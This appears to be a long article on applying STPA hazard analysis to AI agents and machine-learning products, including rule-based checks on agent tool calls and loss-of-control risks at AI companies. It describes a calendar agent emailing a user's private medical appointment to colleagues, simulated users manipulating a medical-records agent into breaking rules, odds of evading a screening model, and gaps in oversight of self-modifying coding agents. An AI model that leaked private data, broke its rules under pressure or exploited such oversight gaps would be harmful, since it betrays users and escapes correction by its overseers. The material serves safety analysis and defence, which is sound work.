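In one loop, the Corporate Chief Engineer's Office uses guidance and training to get managers to report bad news. The feedback to the office is the number of negative items and where they come from. In another loop, the developer tunes the first model until it meets a required false-positive rate, so that reviewers don't get too many false alarms.

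Crombie and Byrne treat these two loops separately, but together they can hide a real problem. In an invented example, five customers face the same shortage. The guidance is weak, so three managers leave the shortage out of their reports. The other two mention it mildly, as in "deliveries have been a little slow". Neither sentence passes the strict threshold the developer set to avoid false alarms, so the reviewers receive nothing.

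If the office counts only the negative items that the model finds, it may not be able to tell whether a count of zero means that there is no shortage, that the managers are not reporting one, or that the threshold is too strict. Recording where the items come from helps a little, because a group that never reports bad news would stand out.

Testing the model on labelled reports would show how often it misses mild wording, but not that three reports left out the shortage, because the test contains only what managers wrote.

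STPA can account for this kind of interaction. For each loop, Crombie and Byrne considered an inadequate control algorithm, an unsafe input from another controller and a failure of the controller itself, which gave 39 loss scenarios. They also list 19 scenarios with a flawed process model and 25 with inadequate feedback. The three counts add up to 83, but Crombie and Byrne give the total as 69. Another 86 scenarios cover correct commands that don't have the intended effect. The analysts proposed over 100 ways to reduce the risks, many of them about planning, staffing and reviews rather than the models.

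### A medical appointment in an email to colleagues

The Aerospace system only reads text and leaves the decision to a reviewer, whereas a language-model agent also acts. It chooses which tools to use, such as a calendar or an email account, and the result of each step influences the next. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) write in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers seldom look for hazards in such products before they occur. All three have since worked on ways to turn hazard analysis into rules for agents.

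*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. The user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then notifies colleagues in an email that mentions the medical appointment.

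Every tool worked, and nobody attacked the system. The user approved a step, but the agent had asked only about the meeting time, not the email's contents.

Doshi and colleagues made up this agent to explain their method, so they had no product, users or incident records to study. They chose a narrow task because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything.

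### From values to rules

Their version of STPA starts with the stakeholders. The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at the meeting are indirect ones. The analyst lists what each of them values and inverts each value to get a loss. The analyst then finds behaviour that could cause the loss, decides which losses are important enough to address, and writes requirements. Requirements need interpretation, so the analyst also turns each one into a specification that a program can check.

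| | Privacy | Timely communication |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | The user | Other people at the meeting |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly notifies everyone else at the event of any change |
| Specification | Event details are private to anyone not attending, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient | One email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event |

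The privacy specification only requires the program to check whether Bob is attending the appointment, not to recognise an embarrassing illness. Bob isn't attending, so the program must not include the appointment's details in an email to him.

This makes the rule easier to enforce but changes what it covers. If the user types "I'm seeing a doctor at noon, please move my meeting with Bob", the private information is in the chat, not in an event. The requirement forbids the agent from sharing that information, but the specification mentions only event details.

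The specification can also be too strict. It requires information to be kept at least as private as whatever it came from. The agent proposed 3 p.m. because of the medical appointment, so on a literal reading the new meeting time is also private and the agent couldn't tell it to Bob. Developers would have to make an exception for meeting times.

A language model makes this problem worse because everything it has read can influence what it writes. If the agent lists 20 events and one is private, a cautious program has to treat the whole email as private. Researchers have tried to avoid this by hiding some data from the model or by tracking which data influenced the result.

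### Four ways to handle a tool call

Doshi and colleagues want a separate program to intercept each tool call before it happens, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. The program would apply four kinds of rules:

- A blocklist forbids an action. Private data may not go into an email.
- A mustlist requires an action. After changing an event, the agent must email each attendee.
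- An allowlist permits an action without asking. The first email to each attendee after a change doesn't need the user's approval.
- A confirmation rule asks the user. The agent may include private information only if the user agrees.

The allowlist exists because people who have to approve every step soon stop reading the approval requests. The rules can conflict. One cautious option in the paper is to block all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. The agent has to see the events to find a scheduling conflict, so this would also block the emails that the mustlist requires. A more flexible option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

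The program also needs information about which data are private. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that currently makes such information optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to label what it can do, how confidential its data are and how far others can trust its output. If a label is "unsure", the program prompts the user. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need some form of certification.

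### What the Alloy check proves

To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a modelling language based on logic. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that isn't authorised to receive it. Alloy's analyser then searched every sequence of steps, up to a fixed limit, for a leak. With three tools, for example, there are 243 possible sequences of five calls, before counting the different data each call could carry.

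The analyser quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an external email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. It also confirmed that the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants, so the rules did not simply block every email, which would also have prevented leaks.

The proof applies to the Alloy model, within the chosen limit. It assumes that the labels are correct and nothing can bypass the program that checks the calls. Doshi and colleagues hadn't yet built that program, so they couldn't measure how often it would interrupt users or stop useful work.

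### The missing unsafe control actions

The paper has no control structure and no table of unsafe control actions (UCAs). It goes directly from losses to harmful behaviour and requirements. This is quick, but it leaves gaps that the usual third step could reveal. The UCAs below are suggestions:

| Control action | Type | UCA | Do the two specifications cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Does not provide | The agent doesn't email an attendee after moving a meeting | Yes |
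| Send email | Provides | The agent emails details of an event to someone who isn't attending it | Yes |
| Send email | Provides too late | The email arrives after an attendee has left for the meeting | Only partly |
| Change event | Provides | The agent moves a meeting that is more important than the new event | No |

The third UCA could occur if the agent moves the meeting and then waits for the user to approve the wording of the email. The specification requires the email to come next but sets no deadline for it. A possible constraint is that the agent must get any approval it needs before it changes the event.

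Doshi and colleagues mention the danger in the last row, along with overwriting or deleting important events, but neither requirement addresses it. The analyser can't find these gaps, because it only checks the rules that someone has written.

### Benchmark scores and a second model

A benchmark for this agent would probably test whether it resolves the conflict and notifies the right people. The email to Bob does both. An agent that completes 990 of 1,000 tasks would score 99% even if it revealed a private appointment in one of them, unless the benchmark also checked for leaks.

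Many safety benchmarks wouldn't settle the matter either. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven had rules that someone could verify. In one benchmark for customer-management agents, the agent was supposed to refuse to say whether a sales lead was qualified, but to answer a nearly identical question in another task.

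Other hazards come from how people interact with the system rather than from the model itself. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, work done for the US Defense Department, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) applied STPA to language models that look up documents before they answer. Using a fictional team of analysts as their example, they identified six main hazard scenarios. In three of these, someone uses the system for an unauthorised purpose, can't correct a bad answer, or relies on the system too much or too little. Their test plan has no test of the model alone for any of the three, and for the last two it consists entirely of tests with users. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), who used STPA to study language models in safety-critical systems, also found risks in how people interact with the models. They recommend validation and training for engineers, but say researchers still need to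 test whether these work.

A common alternative to fixed rules is to have a second language model screen what the agent does. It would probably recognise that "STD treatment" is private, but it might miss a clinic with an innocent-sounding name or block a harmless email. Suppose it catches 99% of leaks and the agent would otherwise leak something in one of every 1,000 emails. In a million emails there would be 1,000 leaks, and 10 would get through. An attacker who can keep trying has better odds. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

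1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

All these rates are invented. The rule about attendees would stop every leak it covers if the labels are right. But it doesn't cover the remark about the doctor in the user's chat, which a second model might detect. A company could reasonably use both.

### Rules on running agents

Hong and colleagues also tested fixed rules on running agents, which the calendar study didn't do. They used three existing benchmarks, covering airline customer service, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they created one with 88 requirements. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of these directly. The other 38 came from processing a random sample of the 5,138 candidates that an automated STPA had produced.

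Fixed rules could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 relevant requirements across the three benchmarks. Simple program checks are enough for 88 of the 93. For example, a program can refuse to cancel a flight that the customer has already taken. The other five need more complicated rules like the calendar agent's, which track where information goes or control the order of steps. The calendar agent is therefore a harder case than most, and many companies could start with simpler checks.

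In the main experiment, the agents had all the rules in their instructions. The table compares agents with and without the program checks.

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
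| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to get the medical assistant to break a rule, they succeeded in 62% of runs. With the checks, no run broke an enforceable rule. This follows from the design, because the program rejects every action that would break one.

More surprisingly, the checks didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because an agent whose action is rejected gets an error message explaining the problem and can try something else. The improvement is statistically clear for the car and the medical records but not for the airline, where GPT-5 completed one more task out of 50. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably break fewer rules.

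The remaining 33 requirements call for judgement, such as using a neutral tone or not inventing information. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues note that a program could enforce a narrower version by blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But a customer who writes "I want my money back" would then get nothing, so the company has to decide whether guaranteed enforcement justifies blocking such requests.

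### How AI companies control their own agents

AI companies also use agents internally, to write code and do research. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop such changes in time to prevent serious harm. They had no inside access and worked from public safety frameworks, risk reports and laws.

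Alongside STPA, they used a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which checks a description of how an organisation is supposed to work. The analyst builds a control structure from the description and records anything that is missing. In the combined public documents, four of 21 control relationships have no named controller:

- keeping the policy on the agent's access to sensitive resources up to date;
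- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires;
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

Five of the 21 also have no stated feedback. One is an executive safety officer's decision to let staff use a new model before its full audit is complete. The documents don't specify what information the officer receives afterwards, and they don't name anyone with the power to restrict a model's use.

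The frameworks are more specific about technical safeguards, such as limits on which commands an agent can run, but they don't identify who writes and updates the rules behind those safeguards. Someone who reviews each code change may approve many reasonable exceptions without noticing how much freedom they give the agent in total.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have people doing all these jobs without saying so. The gaps are therefore evidence about what outsiders can verify, and they don't prove that a company is badly run. This matters most for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because the law requires them.

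The STPA has six losses, eight hazards and three controllers: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. In one UCA, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The loss scenarios include a slow approval process and a warning that reaches the team late. In a related scenario, nobody stops the agent because each controller assumes that another is dealing with the problem. This is plausible because both the engineer and the oversight team can stop the agent. A company could address this by naming one person who must act and who doesn't need anyone else's approval, but capability tests of the agent wouldn't show whether such a person exists.

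The STPA is weaker on management. Its diagram has nobody above the oversight team, so the analysis can't cover the executives and reporting duties where STECA found most of the missing names. Some links to hazards are also hard to follow. For example, stopping an agent that is working normally would waste time, but the table links it to the hazard of safeguards that don't match the agent's abilities.

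An earlier study, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), lists more organisational causes. It provides prompts to help analysts find loss scenarios for systems that contain AI. The researchers tried the prompts on a fictional intelligence agency whose AI agent looks for bomb threats in chat messages. In their scenarios, the people in charge can't decide what the agent should flag, depend on it too much to correct it, or take too long to approve an update.

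In another of their scenarios, an organisation relaxes its rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. If the chance of an accident were, for illustration, 10% a year, the chance of five years without one would be about 59% (0.9⁵). A period without accidents is therefore weak evidence that the rules were unnecessary.

Barrett and colleagues found their prompts straightforward to apply, but they wrote both the prompts and the example. They also left management and regulators out of the detailed analysis, although they list missing regulation as a cause. The two studies share an author, Sean Fillingham, so their agreement on slow decisions and over-reliance isn't independent confirmation.

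Safeguards can also weaken even when everyone follows the rules. Carlucci and colleagues looked for this with a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in people's work combine. One of their concerns is that agents produce more code while the number of reviewers stays the same. Under the same written policy requiring human review, a team with 500 minutes a day for reviews can spend 10 minutes on each of 50 changes but only two and a half minutes on each of 200.

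Carlucci and colleagues couldn't check whether this happens at any company. They recommend that developers regularly publish summary figures, such as the number of code changes per reviewer and the age of exceptions to the rules, and give an auditor the full data in confidence. Current AI laws generally require companies to publish a safety framework but not figures like these.

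## What the analysis costs and whether language models make it cheaper

Most studies that apply STPA to machine-learning products, including the Continental, DeepSTPA and UniSTPA studies, don't report how many hours the analysis took.

The image-generator study is an exception. Rismani and colleagues put 10 to 12 hours into each of the three STPAs, or 30 to 36 hours in all. That leaves out the three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists and the eight one-hour interviews. If every artist attended all three workshops, the participants alone spent

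15 × 4.5 + 8 × 1 = 75.5 hours.

If each artist attended only one, the total is about 30 hours. Either way, collecting the information took about as long as the three STPAs, or longer, though the FMEAs also used that information. Employees who already knew the product would need less preparation.

Jatho and colleagues report that a team of seven analyzed the opioid scores, but not how many hours they spent. A single eight-hour day for the whole team would be 56 person-hours.

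Most of the other figures come from Google, which first used STPA in 2020 (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, *STPA for Software Systems*, 2025). Its users there are mainly site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running. The best-documented figure is in a Google podcast episode, *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Google engineers also wrote an article for the computing association USENIX about applying STPA to some of the company's most complex systems. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a smaller analysis, apparently also at Google, of a programme that collects training material on generative AI.

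| Source | System | Reported effort | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Image generator | 10 to 12 hours of one person's time for each of three stages | Workshops, interviews and co-authors' comments |
| Jatho and colleagues | Opioid risk scores | Seven people | Hours |
| Jatho and colleagues | Police face recognition | Apparently much the same team | Hours |
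| Google | Road closures on Google Maps | 27 hours across five engineers | About 80% of the control structure, and the time to learn STPA |
| *STPA for Program Management* | Generative-AI training programme | About 50 hours, from three people meeting for an hour a week over four months | The rest of the analysis, which was "not exhaustive" |
| USENIX | Some of Google's most complex systems | "Engineer-weeks" per analysis | The number of weeks, and the time to fix the problems |

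Averaging these figures would be of little use because the analysts stopped at different points. The 27 hours covered a fifth of one fairly simple system, and even two engineer-weeks would be about 80 hours.

### A road closure that never reaches the map

Google planned a system to publish an outside provider's list of road closures on Google Maps. The design looked simple because the system only had to read a file, work out what had changed and write the changes to a database. Reviewers had approved the design, but the developers hadn't built it yet. Theo Klein, a site reliability engineer for Google Maps, asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA.

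The losses were loss of users' trust, failure of the system's mission, and bad publicity. The hazard was that Google Maps was out of sync with the provider's road closures. The main controller was a program called the Snapshot Differ, which compares the provider's newest file with the previous one and sends commands to create or delete closures. The unsafe control action (UCA) was that the Snapshot Differ doesn't send "create road closure" when a closure in the file is missing from Google Maps.

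Klein and colleagues show how this could happen:

1. The provider's first file lists closures on I-95 and 14th Street, and both are on the map.
2. The second file adds 25th Street. The differ notices the addition and sends a command to create the closure, but the command doesn't get through, perhaps because a network request fails.
3. The third file still lists 25th Street. The differ compares it with the second file, finds no change for that street and sends no command.

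The differ would never try again, so Google Maps could send drivers down a street that the city had planned months in advance to close for a parade.

In STPA terms, the differ has the wrong process model. It treats the previous file as a record of what is on the map and gets no feedback from the map itself. The revised design adds that feedback by comparing each new file with the closures actually on Google Maps, so a closure that failed to appear the first time will show up as a difference the next time.

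The scenario starts with a command that doesn't get through, so the slides' description of it as a case in which no component failed isn't quite accurate. The design flaw is that a brief fault has a permanent effect. A more reliable network would make the problem rarer but wouldn't correct a closure that had already been lost. The differ would pass a test on its own because it compares the two files correctly, but a test of the whole system could reveal the flaw if the tester made a command fail and then supplied another file.

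The first session found three flaws, and the developer asked for another. In the end, the team found seven in 27 hours:

27 hours ÷ 7 flaws ≈ 3.9 hours per flaw.

The slides give 26 hours, or 3.7 per flaw. Both figures are low partly because the fixes, which the 27 hours include, only required rewriting a design document. Klein and colleagues estimate that the same defects would have taken months of work after launch. The estimate is plausible, but nobody can check it because the incident never happened.

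At the same rate, analysing the whole control structure would take about 135 hours. The true figure could be quite different, because the unexamined parts may contain fewer flaws or be harder to analyse. Klein says that Google's teams rarely complete an STPA, usually because they find so much in the first 20%. They decide what to fix first by considering how many ways a scenario could occur and how much it would cost to prevent, rather than its probability.

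Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer at Google, presents stopping the analysis early as a deliberate departure from MIT's approach, which he considers suited to nuclear plants but impractical for commercial software. Stopping early seems reasonable for a map, where most mistakes cause a delay, but for an insulin pump the unexamined 80% could include a fatal scenario.

The case is also weak evidence about machine learning. The differ is ordinary software, so the engineers could read its rules and work out exactly what it would do with a third file. If a neural network decided which roads were closed, they could write a similar UCA, but they would need data and tests to find out when the network would make that mistake.

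Klein calls himself a convert and former "STPA hater", and Snover joined Google partly to work on the method. The podcast describes only one of the seven flaws in detail, so outsiders can't judge how serious the others were. Still, reviewers had already approved the design, which is some evidence that Google's usual process would have missed at least some of what STPA found.

The larger analyses may offer better value despite costing more. The USENIX article reports that they found hundreds of scenarios before any caused an outage. It describes a 2021 outage as an example of the kind of problem involved. A program that reduces unused computing quotas received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a quota below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the change as a precaution, but it didn't notify anyone who could have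 stopped it. The analysis of this outage came afterward, but the article says that Google has since anticipated similar problems in many other systems.

### Learning the method

These figures assume that someone on the team already knows STPA. Thomas estimates that becoming proficient takes about 40 hours, which would more than double the hours needed for the road-closure analysis if one of the engineers had to learn the method first. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus explains why Google found it hard to train more analysts.

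Google began its STPA training in 2021 with a class of 40 people. Employees found the standard teaching examples, such as the crash of a Mars lander, interesting but didn't see how the lessons applied to software. The instructors then tried a two-day workshop that covered only the control structure. Its seven participants brought seven unrelated systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. Participants also found it hard to choose the right level of detail for their diagrams.

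A three-day workshop then taught the whole method using a real Google system. Registration filled up within days, but only about half the registrants came, probably because they couldn't spare three days. Most attendees enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems.

This can make training the largest use of time. As an invented example, suppose ten people attend training for three eight-hour days, and two of them each go on to analyse a system. The group spends 240 hours in training, or 120 hours per analysis, which is more than four times as long as the road-closure analysis took.

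Google responded with 30- and 60-minute tutorials to help people decide whether to sign up for the workshop. It was also developing recorded lessons with templates, so that employees would analyse their own system as they learned and have made a good start by the time an expert joined them. Holthaus doesn't report whether this worked.

A company may get some of the benefit of STPA without training everyone in all four steps. Google's software designers usually work from dataflow diagrams, which show where data goes but not which program controls which. Holthaus's example dataflow diagram has 33 boxes, while a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15. One real control structure had only four, and as soon as the analysts drew it, they saw that a controller lacked feedback it needed for its decisions. An expert could draw a control structure with a team in much less time than a full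 STPA takes, though the team would miss anything the later steps might have found.

Google staff have also taught STPA outside the company. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holtaus, 2026) announced an afternoon session for engineers in March 2026. But Google's page on STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, describes the company as "exploring" STAMP. Even at Google, STPA doesn't yet seem to be a routine part of designing software.

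### What 30 practitioners expected

Other companies may find it harder to start. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* reports interviews with 30 people at six companies in the summer of 2022. They were researchers, advisers, managers and engineers who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained STPA in about five minutes, using a new surgical technique as the example, and discussed it for another ten. The interviewer did the same for FMEA.

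The interviewees liked the structure both methods offered. They also liked that STPA starts with the people who could be harmed and makes the analyst consider how a model fits into a larger decision. But they expected several obstacles.

The main obstacle was incentives. Companies reward product teams for launching products and research teams for publishing papers, so both may see a risk analysis as a delay. At some companies, ethics reviews are optional for teams. Reviewers who find a problem may also have no power to make the product team fix it.

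Time was also short, and one research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing a product. Bringing in people from outside the team, such as experts on the communities a product affects, takes longer still because somebody has to find them and explain the product.

Many interviewees had already used something like FMEA, but STPA would require them to learn new concepts and coordinate more teams. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". A research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which is essentially the second step of STPA. Snover describes a similar problem at Google, where teams often fall silent when asked what their system is supposed to achieve.

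These were first impressions from people who had never used STPA, most of them at large companies in North America. Google's experience supports what they said about time, since many people who wanted the training didn't attend. It also suggests that the unfamiliar concepts are an obstacle, because those who did attend rarely continued on their own.

The interviewees also wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before they would explore it. This is reasonable, but the most useful evidence would be how many hours ordinary product teams spend on STPA and what problems they find, and researchers can't collect that until some companies try the method.

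### More than a thousand hazards for two dollars

Language models could save time on STPA because so much of the work is repetitive. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 control actions. Checking each action against the four UCA types can produce 80 UCAs, and considering four kinds of loss scenario for each UCA can produce 320 scenarios. If each scenario took five minutes, which is a made-up figure, the scenarios alone would take almost 27 hours.

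Thomas (2024, *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*) had heard of teams using ChatGPT to analyse safety-critical systems but couldn't find any careful study of its strengths and limitations.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They chose an everyday product to show that hazard analysis can be applied beyond aircraft and cars. The model helped them list 20 stakeholders and 145 losses. It then generated 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2, and merged them into 50 while a person supervised how broad each hazard should be.

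The $2 leaves out most of the cost. Reading all 1,159 hazards at one minute each would take more than 19 hours. Letting the model merge them saves much of that time, but it could merge a serious hazard into a vague one without anyone noticing. Even with 50 hazards, Hong and colleagues explored solutions for only three. They then printed UCAs for only one control action, in which data scientists change the language model or its instructions.

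Some of the output was useful. The researchers say that without a systematic analysis they wouldn't have anticipated the hazard of the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. The later steps also showed that their plan for a monitoring dashboard didn't require anyone to look at it. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a person to check in with the dashboard's operator every month.

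Other entries would probably waste a reviewer's time. One hazard, that the system lacks a central dashboard, describes a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. Another is that the system doesn't support customisation, which is nearly the same as the loss it leads to, "lack of personalization". One printed UCA, that delayed actions can cause inefficiency and frustrate users, has no context and would fit almost any product.

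Hong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. They judged the results themselves and had no independent list of hazards for comparison, so the study can't show what the model missed. They see language models as support for developers' judgement and warn that developers without safety training might do a more superficial analysis with one.

### Satellite faults in an aircraft's brakes

Raeisdanaei and colleagues did measure accuracy. They built a free software library for managing an STPA and used GPT-4o for the last two steps, which identify unsafe control actions (UCAs) and loss scenarios. For the aircraft wheel brake system from the *STPA Handbook*, they gave the model the losses, the hazards, some examples and a picture of the control structure, then asked it for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated the results.

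| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

This looks much better than the results of earlier research. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two studies in which at most about half of a language model's outputs were correct, and a third that found the results unreliable without human intervention.

But the score for loss scenarios is too high. The *Handbook* chapter illustrates hazards with several systems, and the researchers gave the model all of these hazards, including those for a satellite and a nuclear plant. As a result, 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards unrelated to the brakes. In one, a communication error prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful.

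Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by noting, correctly, that a loss scenario doesn't have to involve a UCA. But it does have to involve the system under analysis, and by their own definition a scenario that doesn't is incorrect. Without those 22, only 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) are correct and useful, close to the earlier results.

The five scenarios they print are also weak because each starts with a fault in the autopilot, the wing, the taxiing system, the ground proximity system or the satellite link. None resembles the *Handbook*'s scenario for these brakes, in which a correct wheel-speed reading misleads the controller. The other 45 may be better, but a list of faults would miss accidents in which no part fails, which STPA was designed to find.

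The UCAs stayed closer to the system. An engineer could use the one in which the autobrake stops braking too early during landing. In another, the brake unit doesn't engage the autobrake "when required", which isn't a real context. The model linked that UCA to the hazard of aircraft flying too close together, though wheel brakes have no effect in the air.

The test also can't show how many UCAs were missing, because nobody compared the 50 with a complete list. A model could score 78% and still leave out the most dangerous one. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the *Handbook* during training, which would make the test easier than analyzing a new system. They want to save engineers time but didn't measure how long the work took with or without the model.

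The model did better at checking links between hazards and losses. Its answers matched the *Handbook* on 66 of 75 possible pairs from five systems, or 88%, and it found every link that the *Handbook* includes. Some of the disagreements may be errors in the *Handbook*. For instance, the *Handbook* doesn't link unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient to the loss that covers injuries to non-patients. This is a modest but good use for a language model, because an engineer can check a suggested link in seconds.

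### A tool that analyses itself

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones can do considerably better. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compares several models using the same STPA tool. The tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so the model doesn't choose which UCAs to consider.

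This prevents a model from skipping part of the table without notice, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are good. In one run, a model returned eight incomplete answers. The tool recorded those slots as not applicable and kept a trace of the problem, but an engineer who read only the table could mistake them for actions that are always safe.

For an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 UCAs per system, while GPT-4o produced only 45. The longer list isn't necessarily better, since some of it may be repetition, and it takes longer to check. Assuming, for illustration, five minutes per UCA, reviewing 183 takes about 15 hours and reviewing 45 takes less than four. A more thorough model can therefore increase the human work, though the extra hours may be worthwhile if the longer list includes something serious.

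Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself, since a flawed analysis could lead engineers to build something unsafe. The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its answers, and the engineer on call. One UCA is emailing a report that still contains errors. The matching constraint is that the tool must not send a report until the report passes the checks or an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them. Another hazard is that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

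From this analysis they derived eight rules for how the tool operates, and they combined these with 21 rules for how it writes an STPA. They then had the tool analyse its own description and counted how many of the rules' subjects came up:

| Models | Rules for writing an STPA (of 21) | Rules for operating the tool (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

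The models had all 29 rules in their instructions, so the stronger pair might have repeated them. Two results from the weaker pair make this less likely. With the same instructions, the weaker pair mentioned none of the eight operating rules when it analysed ordinary hardware. When it analysed the tool with no rules, it covered six of the eight, more than it did with all 29.

The researchers report that an earlier run seemed to show that the full set of rules greatly improved this score, but the improvement disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings.

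The weakest part of the study is its judge, a program that searched the text for certain words and phrases. It measured whether an analysis mentioned a subject, not whether the analysis was right about it. The program's scores also depended on how the researchers described the tool. A 66-word description led to four of the eight operating rules, a 227-word description of the same tool to three, and a 490-word description to all eight. When GPT-4o judged the same analyses, its agreement with the program was only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

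No safety engineers scored the results. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can misjudge how serious hazards are or miss those that depend on specialist knowledge, but the study doesn't show how often this happens.

Another experiment is more useful to a company that wants to use a language model for STPA. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard or leaving out a UCA type, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 without any rules, 1.05 with general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with 21 specific rules. The researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, so other tests may not show as large an improvement. But it makes sense that telling a model to cover all four UCA types works better than telling it to be helpful.

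Together, these experiments cost tens of dollars in model fees, so whether language models make STPA cheaper depends almost entirely on how many hours people spend preparing the input, checking the output and looking for what is missing. None of these studies recorded those hours.

A company could run a small trial to learn what STPA costs and whether a language model reduces that cost. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured hazard analysis try STPA on one narrow problem, track its cost, and record the number and severity of the new loss scenarios it finds. It estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. To test the language model too, one team could work by hand and another with the model, and an outside engineer could then judge both lists without knowing which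 team produced each. The hours counted for the second team would have to include time spent rejecting irrelevant suggestions from the model, such as satellite faults in an analysis of brakes.

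## Whether STPA finds more than other methods

A trial like this would show what STPA costs, but not whether it finds problems that testing the model would miss. Finding that out would require several teams to examine the same product for the same number of hours, some using STPA and others testing the model. One team per method wouldn't be enough, because one team may be better than the other. All the teams would hand in their findings before launch. Reviewers would later compare the findings with the incidents that followed, without knowing which method each finding came from.

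Suppose the product has 40 incidents in its first year. The STPA teams had described 24 of them and the testers 20, including 12 that both had described. STPA would then have found 12 that testing missed, testing would have found eight that STPA missed, and the other eight would have surprised everyone. (These numbers are invented.)

A company that acts on the findings will prevent some of the incidents, so the better method could look worse. Researchers can avoid this by testing the methods on an older system with a known history and not telling the analysts what went wrong.

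No published study of a machine-learning product appears to have done all of this. In the image-generator study, one person did both the STPA and the FMEA. The radiotherapy team in Boston compared its list with real treatments, but it kept updating the list, and no second team used another method.

STPA has had at least one blind test outside machine learning. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018), a set of slides that Thomas presented to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the test, which used a flow control system for emergency cooling water. The system had caused trouble in operation without any component failing, and STPA identified the problem. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only one problem, of exactly the kind STPA was designed to find, and Thomas helped develop the method.

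### Twenty-one students and three methods

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* compares STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, who also worked on the Continental analysis, divided 21 students in Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. Each group then agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

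| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

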